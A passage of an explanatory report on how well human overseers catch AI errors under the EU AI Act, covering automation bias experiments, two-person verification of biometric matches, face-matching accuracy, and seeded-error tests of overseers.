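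It mattered most who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI outperformed people, adding them made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One study in the analysis used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
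| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no good basis for choosing between their own judgement and the system's. If this explanation is right, oversight will be least reliable where the system outperforms its overseers, which will happen more often as models improve.

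The pattern has held for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and had 1,955 results from 420 papers by October. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so individual entries may contain mistakes.

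These averages are a weak reason to remove the person from a high-risk system. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents a few disastrous decisions may be worth having, and most of the experiments did not measure whether reviewers prevented such decisions. The experiments do undermine the assumption that a human check never makes a decision worse.

### What reduces over-reliance

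Two experiments from 2026 give mixed support for the previous section's suggestion to hide the system's answer until reviewers have recorded their own. Columbia DBMI's summary *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study led by Orson Xu in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, assessed skin conditions with an AI tool. Participants deferred to the AI more if they saw its suggestion before making their own assessment. Doctors did too, especially when the suggestion came with an explanation.

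In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors written cases and tested the effect of a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources only, 82% when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The overall difference between the two orders was not significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

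The two results are compatible. Seeing the AI's answer first makes people follow it more, and in Everett and colleagues' trial that usually helped, because the AI was good and nobody had planted errors. An organisation that wants the best average result might show the answer first. An organisation that relies on the person to catch the system's mistakes should ask for the person's judgement first, even though this loses some of the time the system was meant to save.

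The software should also hide the person's answer from the model until the model has produced its own. In Everett and colleagues' trial, some doctors answered first and typed their diagnoses into the system before it responded. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A caseworker who gets their own opinion back in this way may mistake it for confirmation.

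The evidence that explanations help is weaker than their popularity suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. In the 2026 update, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone, but this comparison was exploratory and the experiments also differed in other ways.

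In Xu's experiment, explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Taken at face value, these figures imply that explanations would help laypeople on average as long as the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. But explanations would also make them worse at catching the AI's errors, which is an overseer's main job. Doctors' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation came with bad advice, and medical students were more easily misled than experienced doctors.

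Studies of AI explanations often don't measure whether the explanations help people catch mistakes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed studies of how clinicians respond to explanations. Of the 33 studies that measured trust, 24 reported a positive effect, but more trust is an improvement only if the system's output is correct in the case at hand. Only six studies measured safety, of which two reported a positive effect, two a negative effect, one a mixed effect and one no effect.

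Warnings about specific cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

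The trial can't show which of the cues caused the effect. The lights help only when the other models recognise the error. If they all miss it, the doctor sees a green light on a wrong answer and may check it less carefully than with no light.

All the doctors in that trial and in the 2025 trial had been trained in AI. Those in the 2025 trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and the result shows that trained people remain vulnerable. Neither trial included untrained doctors, so they don't show whether the training helped. There is better evidence that experience in the job helps, from the radiologists, the aneurysm readers and Xu's doctors. A deployer should weigh experience seriously when choosing overseers, and should remember that heavy automation can erode the skill they need.

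The evidence on workload is mostly indirect. Anthropic's paid testers, described in the section on autonomy levels, blocked fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had already seen. This is a good reason to limit how many decisions a person reviews in a row, but the experiment did not test such a limit. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also read faster over time, which could reflect practice or fading attention.

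Making overseers answer for their decisions can reduce automation bias. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less of it among people who had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy. Dratsch also recommends accountability as a safeguard, though his experiment did not test it. The effect depends on what people have to account for. A recruiter who answers only for how quickly posts are filled has a reason to accept the system's list, and the Joint Research Centre's interviews suggest that many would accept it.

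An organisation can also divide the task, giving software and people the parts each does better. Of the more than 100 experiments in the 2024 analysis, only three had fixed such a division in advance, and their combined gain was not statistically significant. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, again in an exploratory comparison. A benefits agency could have software add up the payslips and a caseworker assess the family's circumstances. This may lead to better decisions on awards, but someone still has to check the software's calculations.

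### Awareness is not prevention

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The Act names no other cognitive bias, and its drafting history contains no explanation of why.

The experiments give little reason to expect that a paragraph about automation bias in the manual would help much, although a provider could read the provision as a duty to notify. The doctors in the 2025 trial had taken a course on evaluating AI output, and the Joint Research Centre had warned its participants about the discrimination that the system later caused.

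Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading. Because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", they think that measures to raise awareness must actually work, and that providers should have to take proportionate steps, supported by evidence, to reduce automation bias itself. The word "effectively" supports them, but point (b) mentions only awareness. A provider could reply that the legislators would have written a duty to prevent automation bias if they had wanted one.

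The duty in point (b) falls on the provider, which controls the screen design and the instructions, but automation bias occurs at the deployer's offices, where workload, training, tiredness and the working environment all contribute to it. The deployer's staffing duty in Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26(2) can plausibly be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must address the causes they control. Until a court or the Commission confirms this reading, a bank that gives its reviewers 40 seconds per application can point out that the only express duty falls on the software provider.

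A breach would be hard to prove in either case. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision is rarely enough to show bias, because a careful person could have made the same mistake. An investigator would need to review many decisions or have an expert examine the working conditions. Time stamps might show, for example, that an official approved 90 files in 20 minutes.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer for judging the overseer's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment system whose provider treats the results as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. From ten women and ten men, the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test, but the deployer may still consider the selection fair. EU non-discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage, so the provider's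 figure does not settle whether an overseer who accepted the selection was biased.

Overseers can also override outputs that are correct. A provider worried about Article 14(4)(b) could design its system to make overseers doubt its outputs, so that they override more often. The deployer would pay for the needless corrections, and some applicants would lose a loan or an interview that the system had rightly recommended. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the Act's exclusive focus on automation bias may imply that the legislators found mistaken overrides more acceptable.

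Automation bias can also matter for systems that are exempt from Article 14. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt some systems that only support a human assessment. If people tend to adopt such a system's suggestions, its influence may be much greater than the provider assumed in its self-assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier would require providers to consider this bias before they claim the exemption.

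They also propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people interact with AI, so that the required measures change as the evidence does. They chose to work through standards because they thought legislators were unlikely to amend the Act. Legislators did amend it in 2026, but left Article 14(4)(b) unchanged.

### Showing that oversight works before relying on it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, he argued, the requirement does harm, because it lets an agency adopt a flawed system on the grounds that somebody will check it, and lets both the agency and the vendor blame someone else when the check fails.

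An official may, for example, have six minutes to review each file. The agency chose the system and set the workload, but the official's name is on the decision. After a scandal, an inquiry may well ask why the official did not press the override button, though it would be better to ask why anyone expected the official to do so under that workload.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to adopt the system. The AI Act requires only part of this. The provider must assess its oversight measures in the technical documentation, but it does not have to publish the result, and Article 14 doesn't expressly require an experiment with real overseers.

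The evidence since 2022 supports Green's demand for proof that oversight works more than it supports a general claim that people cannot oversee AI. Cardiologists caught most of AMIE's hallucinations, and the most experienced aneurysm readers resisted the false alarms, but recruiters and bankers did not stop the discrimination. Because the results vary so much, it is hard to assume that oversight of a new system will succeed or fail, so someone has to test it.

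*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A benefits official meets the first two if they can change an award and see the payslips behind it. They lack self-control if they are too exhausted to concentrate, and they fail the fourth condition if they mainly want to clear the queue.

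The Act covers the first two conditions fairly well. Article 14(4) provides for an override and for the ability to interpret outputs, and Article 26(2) requires that overseers have authority. The Act covers the other conditions less well. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how the system had graded each applicant and were free to reject its advice, but many lacked a reason to use that freedom against discrimination, and some used it to favour the applicants they preferred.

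Careful selection and training might produce better overseers, but Johann Laux expects that some will fail. His 2024 paper *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* borrows from the design of democratic institutions, which limit what any one office-holder can do because that person may be mistaken or biased. His principles include giving reasons for decisions, appointing overseers for limited periods, deciding collectively, and making decisions open to legal challenge.

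A benefits agency could apply these ideas by requiring a written reason for accepting a risky output as well as for overriding one, moving officials to other work after a fixed term, and having a second official decide some files separately. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its own study, recommends similar measures, including continuously monitoring results and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Telling an official that they accepted all of last month's wrong awards would be a much more specific warning than a paragraph in a manual, but the agency can do this only if it finds out which awards were wrong.

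## Two-person verification of biometric identifications

Having a second person decide separately limits the damage that one tired or biased overseer can do. The AI Act requires this only for remote biometric identification systems. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

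The provider's oversight measures must "ensure" this result. A line in the manual recommending a second opinion would hardly be enough, because a hurried officer could ignore it.

### Which identifications need two people

A remote biometric identification system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on logging gives two examples: police searching for a suspect's photograph among those of known criminals, and a system comparing passers-by with a watchlist. The recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes one-to-one verification, which only confirms that people are who they claim to be. An airport gate that compares travellers with their own passport photos therefore needs no second reviewer.

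Some systems are harder to classify. A passport office may search all its existing photographs to see whether an applicant already holds a passport under another name. The search covers a whole database, but the applicant submitted the photograph, which arguably counts as active involvement.

The Act prohibits police, with some exceptions, from identifying people in real time in publicly accessible spaces (Verfassungsblog, *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification*, 2024). Much of the police work under the two-person rule will therefore probably involve recorded images. Even if a police force described a match as a mere lead, searching someone's home because of it would be an action based on the identification.

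### How much the exception leaves

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Authorities have the most reason to identify people at a distance in these fields. If every member state used the exception in full, the rule would mainly bind private companies, such as a stadium operator looking for banned fans, and public bodies with other tasks.

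Police need two reviewers unless a law treats the requirement as disproportionate. Under the wording of the European Commission's consolidated text, a police force could not exempt itself by internal order. But paragraph 5 contains no test of proportionality and does not require a substitute safeguard. The rest of Article 14, including the overseer's ability to override a match, still applies to an exempt authority.

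The argument for an exception is strongest when minutes matter, for example if a watchlist alert concerns someone about to board a train. Even then, two people can examine the images at the same time, so the check takes only as long as the slower of them needs. The main burden is having two competent people on duty, but a small border post could send the images to a colleague elsewhere. A second check hardly seems disproportionate for a search of last week's camera footage.

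A national exemption would make no practical difference until the rule starts to apply in December 2027.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 4% of false matches (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, both will confirm 12% (0.2 × 0.6).

The rule also blocks some true matches, because a single rejection is enough. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of true matches and the two work independently, both confirm 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and the rule loses the other 19%. If the second reviewer repeats 60% of the first one's wrong rejections, both wrongly reject the same 6% of true matches, so the loss falls to 10% + 10% − 6% = 14%.

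The value of a confirmed match also depends on how many false matches the system produces. The table is based on a hypothetical 1,000 possible matches, of which 900 are false.

| | One reviewer | Two independent reviewers | Two reviewers, 60% of mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches confirmed | 180 | 36 | 108 |
| True matches confirmed | 90 | 81 | 86 |
| Share of confirmed matches that are right | 33% | 69% | 44% |

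Even with two independent reviewers, almost a third of the confirmed matches are wrong. Police would still need other evidence before arresting anyone.

Reviewers can repeat each other's mistakes without speaking, because some pairs of faces mislead almost everyone. Suppose that 100 of 400 false matches are close lookalikes, and that each reviewer wrongly confirms 65% of these and 5% of the other 300. Each reviewer then confirms 80 false matches, or 20% as before. But about 43 of the matches they confirm, or 11% of the 400, are the same, even if they work separately. Face recognition software makes this worse because it searches for lookalikes.

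A second reviewer does not correct differences between groups either. In the British police test described earlier, the false match rates at the lower threshold were 5.5% for Black subjects and 0.04% for White subjects. If reviewers let through 4% of the wrong candidates in every group, those rates would fall to 0.22% and 0.0016%, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

Article 14(5) may also leave a loophole, because it requires confirmation by "at least two" people but does not expressly forbid a deployer to ask a third when one of the first two says no. With the same independent error rates, asking a third person would let through 10.4% of false matches instead of 4%, and lose only 2.8% of true ones. That may be a reasonable compromise if the deployer has chosen it in advance, but the rule would be almost worthless if the deployer kept asking people until two confirmed the match.

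### How well people match faces

The 20% in the example is realistic, and optimistic in some conditions. People recognise familiar faces very well but are much worse at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger.

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked 30 passport officers in Sydney to compare students standing in front of them with photographs on a screen. The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the false photographs and rejected 6% of the valid ones. The test was in some ways easier than detecting real fraud, because the photographs were only a few days old and the researchers chose each impostor from a small, varied group, whereas a criminal can look for a good likeness.

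In a later test with pairs of photographs, some taken two years apart, officers were no more accurate overall than students. Across both groups, participants recognised 71% of the true pairs and rejected 89% of the false ones. At those rates, two independent reviewers who both had to confirm each match would accept only about 1% of false matches but reject about half of the true ones. A police force could reasonably object to that loss, but using more accurate reviewers would be a better remedy.

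Long service did not make the officers more accurate. They had done the job for more than eight years on average, and nearly all had taken a short course in comparing faces. White and colleagues suggest that officers rarely find out whether they were right, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

Checking the results of a database search is harder than checking one pair of faces. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people a passport photograph and the eight faces that commercial software had ranked as most similar. Half of the lists contained the right person. Participants had 18 seconds to pick a face or say that none matched.

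| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone choosing at random among the nine possible answers would be right 11% of the time. The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces, though they missed the right person about as often as everyone else. Picking fewer wrong faces can help prevent wrongful arrests, but the group had only seven people, and the study cannot separate the effects of talent, training and experience.

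A reviewer's job title is a poor guide to their accuracy. UNSW (2018) describes a later study in which individual accuracy ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 100%, with wide variation even among trained forensic examiners. David White, one of the researchers, called this a problem because courts commonly hear from only one examiner. Because of this variation, one of two qualified reviewers could also add very little.

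Testing candidates before appointing them helps somewhat. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018), 114 students took several face tests and then reviewed lists of faces chosen by software. On average, they wrongly flagged someone in 20.8% of lists that did not contain the right person. Students who had scored well above average on the tests were right on 77.9% of lists a week later, compared with 70.5% for the whole group. The best predictor was performance on an earlier version of the same task, so a deployer should test reviewers on the kind of images they will see. Short training is less reliable. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* cites courses lasting hours or days that improved accuracy by around 6% or not at all.

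Most of these tests also have a far higher share of false pairs than many real checks. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of false pairs when half of all pairs were false, but nearly 50% when a tenth were. Two independent reviewers who each missed half of the false pairs would together miss a quarter. The effect of rarity matters most for systems that are usually right, because their reviewers see few false matches and come to expect true ones.

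### How a suggestion sways the reviewer

A reviewer who receives a possible match already knows that the software rated the faces as similar. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested how much such knowledge affects people's judgments. Volunteers judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and were told that the labels came from either a computer or another person.

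Volunteers wrongly matched 19% of pairs of different people's faces when the pairs had no label, 25% when the label was "same person" and 17% when it was "different people". The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before volunteers called them a match, without making volunteers worse at telling faces apart. Labels from a human had the same effect as labels from a computer, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than distrusted a computer's.

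A second reviewer who can see the first one's verdict is in a similar position. With these figures, two independent reviewers without labels would let through 0.19 × 0.19 = 3.6% of false matches. If the second reviewer saw the first one's confirmation, they would let through 0.19 × 0.25 = 4.8%, a third more. The effect may be larger in a police station, where the first reviewer could be the second one's superior.

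Real software is usually right, which makes it harder to ignore. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an experiment in which 129 people judged 65.3% of pairs of faces correctly by themselves and 78.9% after seeing a simulated system's answer. Participants knew that the system alone was right 92.3% of the time. They did worse than the system because they overruled some of its correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones.

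When the system was wrong, its answer often led people to abandon a correct one. This happened in 33% of cases where their first answer had been a guess, but in only 7% where they had been certain. The system made only six errors per participant, so the experiment provides little evidence about how time pressure affects this.

How the system presents its answer may also matter. Mueller and colleagues found that showing only "match" or "mismatch" made people more willing to call two faces a match, while showing a similarity score did not. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, found that scores can also mislead. They showed 149 members of the public an image of a robber and three lookalikes, all presumably innocent, with randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the face with the highest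 score as the most similar. The scores did not affect whom they chose, but 74% chose one of the three when the right answer was "none of them".

In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with randomly assigned personal details. Participants most often picked the man who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes. Reviewers do not need a suspect's criminal record to compare two faces, and if both see it beside the photograph, it can push them towards the same mistake.

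### Separate verdicts or a joint one

Two people can also match faces more accurately by discussing them. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, had students match faces alone and then discuss new pairs of faces with a partner until they agreed. On a difficult test, the partners were right 86.7% of the time, compared with an average of 80.6% for the better member of each pair working alone. The weaker members also did better when they later worked alone again.

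Article 14(5) requires separate verification, so a joint verdict would not satisfy it. The experiment did not compare discussion with two separate confirmations, and students with nothing at stake may discuss a face more freely than a junior officer would with a sergeant. Deployers could still pair weak and strong reviewers to discuss practice cases in training.

Other researchers average separate judgements. Each person rates how sure they are that two images show the same person, and the average rating decides. Balsdon and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a true match gets a higher rating than a false one. It rose from 87% for one student to 94% for the average of three. Averaging the ratings of more than eight people added little.

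Requiring two people to confirm a match reduces false matches but also rejects some true ones. Averaging the reviewers' confidence can reduce both kinds of error, but it can also let one very confident reviewer outweigh another's doubts. The Act requires each of the two people to confirm the match, so a deployer could use the average only as an additional check.

*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, the study that UNSW describes, found that one examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. But Article 14(5) counts only natural persons, so an algorithm cannot replace the second reviewer. The proposed match also already reflects the output of the software that produced it. A different algorithm might be useful as a third check, especially if it tends to make different mistakes.

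### What the draft standards cover

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a separate clause on remote biometric identification. DIN's contents list gives five headings but not the requirements.

"Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" suggests that the software itself must block a match until the reviews are complete. An effective block would require confirmation from two different user accounts and keep the match out of other police systems until both had confirmed it. Otherwise an officer could read the name on the screen and act on it before anyone had checked it.

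The clause also covers the review process, its interface and "manual reviewer independence mechanisms". The experiments suggest that these mechanisms should hide each reviewer's verdict until both have decided, and leave out personal details unrelated to the face. They could also mix in pairs that the system considers different, so that seeing a pair on the screen no longer hints that it is a match. Even with these measures, both reviewers could still mistake the same lookalike for a match.

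Passing a realistic matching test would be better evidence of a reviewer's competence than a certificate or a minimum number of years in the job. Those would be easy to check, but the passport studies give little reason to rely on either.

The remaining heading covers documentation. For these systems, the separate draft on logging has headings on the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the "natural persons involved in review". A log with two names shows that two people took part, but not that they worked separately. To show that they did, the log would also need to record when each person opened the images, what the screen showed and when they gave their verdict.

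## Testing and recording whether oversight works

A deployer can easily show an inspector its overseers, override button and written procedure, but it is harder to show that these reduce harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that reduces harm, and describes three increasingly demanding ways to do so: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and working with it so that the two together do better than either alone. In the experiments described earlier, people working with AI did not meet the third standard on average, so a practical test mainly measures how well overseers catch errors and take over.

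### What a checklist can establish

Auditors often test compliance with a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, suggest some items for Article 14: the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI, the overseer has had adequate training, and the system has a stop button.

A checklist can identify missing requirements. If an official's account has no permission to change an award, for example, a checklist can show that oversight fails without an experiment. But a tick for training shows little more than attendance. In the 2025 trial described earlier, planted errors misled doctors despite their training. A longer checklist does not solve this. Langer and colleagues point out that it could grow without end, for example to cover particular skills or the maximum length of a shift.

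The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers count how many faulty outputs they notice and correct. This measures oversight directly, but it requires people who know how to design such studies, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the checklist's results are not clear enough. This would save small companies some money, but a fully ticked checklist can be misleading even when its results seem clear.

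Fairness is especially hard to test because there may be no agreed right answer, as in the earlier example of the 80% selection rule. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, a company can claim in hindsight that almost any arrangement was the best possible. Writing down a pass mark before the test removes much of that freedom.

### A seeded-error test, step by step

A seeded error is a wrong output that testers insert to see whether the overseer catches it. AESIA, the Spanish agency, recommends building a "forced error" mode into the system for this. In its benefits example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official has to spot the problem, mark the output as wrong and enter the right amount.

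AESIA leaves the details open. A benefits agency could run the test like this:

1. Choose errors from the risk analysis and from mistakes the system has really made, such as treating one month of overtime as regular pay. Include omissions, such as a disability supplement that the system failed to propose.
2. Ask two experienced caseworkers to work out the right award for each file separately, and drop any file on which they disagree.
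3. Mix the wrong outputs with correct ones in a copy of the system that cannot send letters or payments.
4. Give the officials their usual workload and time per file. Tell them that some outputs may be wrong, but not which ones.
5. Record whether the official accepted or overrode each output, what they entered instead and how long they took.
6. Calculate the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden, both overall and for each type of case.
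7. Compare these figures with the pass marks, and repeat the test after a major update, a change of staff or a rise in workload.

If an official notices an error but replaces it with another wrong amount, the agency should count the case separately, as an error detected but not corrected.

An official's detection rate can be estimated more precisely when the test includes more seeded errors. If an official catches 70 of 100, the true rate probably lies between 60% and 78% (a 95% interval), so it remains unclear whether that person meets a pass mark of 75%. With 14 out of 20, the interval is 48% to 85%. If ten officials face ten errors each, the combined result is an estimate for the team and is little use for assessing any one official.

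People may concentrate harder when they know they are taking a test, and a short test will miss the effects of tiredness. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study of airport screeners with a high workload. The share of prohibited items they detected began to fall after ten minutes and fell faster the longer they continued.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an AI agent's errors by reviewing only its outputs, and that they need to assess its actions while it is running. An oversight test for an agent should therefore include wrong steps in the middle of a task, such as a payment to the wrong account, and measure whether the overseer intervenes before each one takes effect.

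### What the results mean

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from background noise, counts false alarms as well as errors caught. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Its main measure is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs overridden)

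Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve. An overseer who catches 70% of errors and wrongly overrides 10% of correct outputs has a d′ of 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. An overseer who cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones has a d′ of 0.

The table compares this person, overseer A, with two others. Each reviews 10,000 live outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

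| Overseer | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | d′ | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 70 | 990 |
| B | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | 90 | 3,960 |
| C | 30% | 1% | 1.8 | 30 | 99 |

B catches the most errors but is the worst at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. A and C are equally good at that, but C wants stronger evidence before overriding. If C's employer wants more errors caught, a clearer rule on when to override may be enough. B probably needs training or better information.

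Overseer A makes 14 wrong overrides for every right one because there are 99 times as many correct outputs as wrong ones. If every wrong override led to a wrong decision, A would turn 100 errors into 1,020, including 990 new ones and the 30 that A missed. A would do more good than harm only if missing an error was more than 14 times as bad as wrongly overriding a correct output. That may be true when a missed error is an insulin overdose and a wrong override only delays a dose, but it is unlikely when either mistake gives a family the wrong award.

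A second check makes this much less harmful. Suppose each of A's 1,060 overrides takes effect only if another reviewer confirms it, and that this reviewer has the same error rates as A but makes mistakes independently. That leaves 49 correct overrides and 99 wrong ones. The agency misses 21 errors that A had caught but avoids 891 wrong overrides, and the second reviewer sees about a tenth of the files. In practice the gain will be smaller, because reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

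Automatic alerts have the same problem. An alert with A's error rates would sound 1,060 times, and staff who find that 14 of every 15 alerts are false have good reason to ignore the next one. When errors are rare, reducing false alarms can matter more than catching a few more errors. Halving A's rate of wrong overrides would prevent 495 wrong overrides, while raising the share of errors caught from 70% to 80% would correct only ten more outputs.

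A test with many errors hides this. If half of 200 test files were wrong, A would make 70 correct overrides and only ten wrong ones. Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare, as in the face-matching experiment described earlier. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare.

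Testing at a realistic error rate takes a lot of reviewing time, however. If 1% of files are wrong, a test with 100 seeded errors needs 10,000 files, which take 1,000 hours to review at six minutes each. Raising the rate to 10% cuts this to 100 hours. Most agencies will have to accept a rate of around 10% and treat the share of errors caught as optimistic.

### Seeding errors in live work

Airports already seed errors in live work with software called threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the picture removed.

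Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025). Screeners who found more of the fictional threats were also more likely to find real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items, about 79%, than of the fictional ones. Some of the projected images look artificial, which may make them easier to spot. So a person who catches 90% of seeded errors may not catch 90% of real ones.

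It took about 100 projections per screener to rank screeners roughly. When a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard of reliability, which took 214 projections on average. A benefits official who reviews 100 files a week, two of them seeded, would need almost a year to review even 100 seeded files. Most deployers could therefore use live seeding to measure a team but not to judge individuals. The airport data also lacked usable figures on false alarms, so the researchers could not calculate d′.

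Seeding can also help people find rare errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a rare letter T among Ls. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T, and showed the students where it was, the students found more of the other Ts without raising more false alarms. In further experiments the students looked for two different letters, and the benefit was mostly limited to the letter that the researchers seeded often. If an agency seeds only overtime errors, its officials might get better at spotting those but no better at spotting forged payslips. Seeding may also add less than a second reviewer would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

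AESIA opposes seeding errors in live work. It wants providers to limit the forced error mode to test environments, because using it in production could cause a real error. If a tired doctor approved a deliberately wrong insulin dose, the patient might inject it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is more favourable. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests building "simulated anomalies" into overseers' work and gives the airport system as an example.

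The two positions can be reconciled, because the danger depends on what happens if the overseer misses the seeded error. A false insulin dose could kill someone if the overseer misses it, whereas a fictional gun harms nobody. A benefits agency could insert complete fictional applications, rather than false outputs about real families, and have its software block any payment on them. If some of these applications came with correct outputs, the agency could also measure how often overseers wrongly override the system.

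Even this test has drawbacks. Officials would spend time on invented families while real ones waited, and the agency would have to keep the invented cases out of its statistics and any data used to retrain the system. The test would also stop working if officials learned to recognise the invented cases. AESIA's restriction seems right for a system that can cause physical or irreversible harm.

### Why override rates and review times mislead

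Most deployers will find it easier to count overrides than to run a seeded-error test. EDPS mentions an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS reasonably thinks this raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was, but they can't be settled from this figure alone, and the same is true of the 97% approval rate for coding agents. The officers may have overridden every incorrect recommendation and no others, or they may have overridden 5% of cases at random.

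The override rate can also stay almost the same when the system gets much worse. If a faulty update raises the number of errors in 10,000 outputs from 100 to 200, overseer A's overrides rise only from 1,060 to 1,120. A manager could easily mistake this increase for normal variation.

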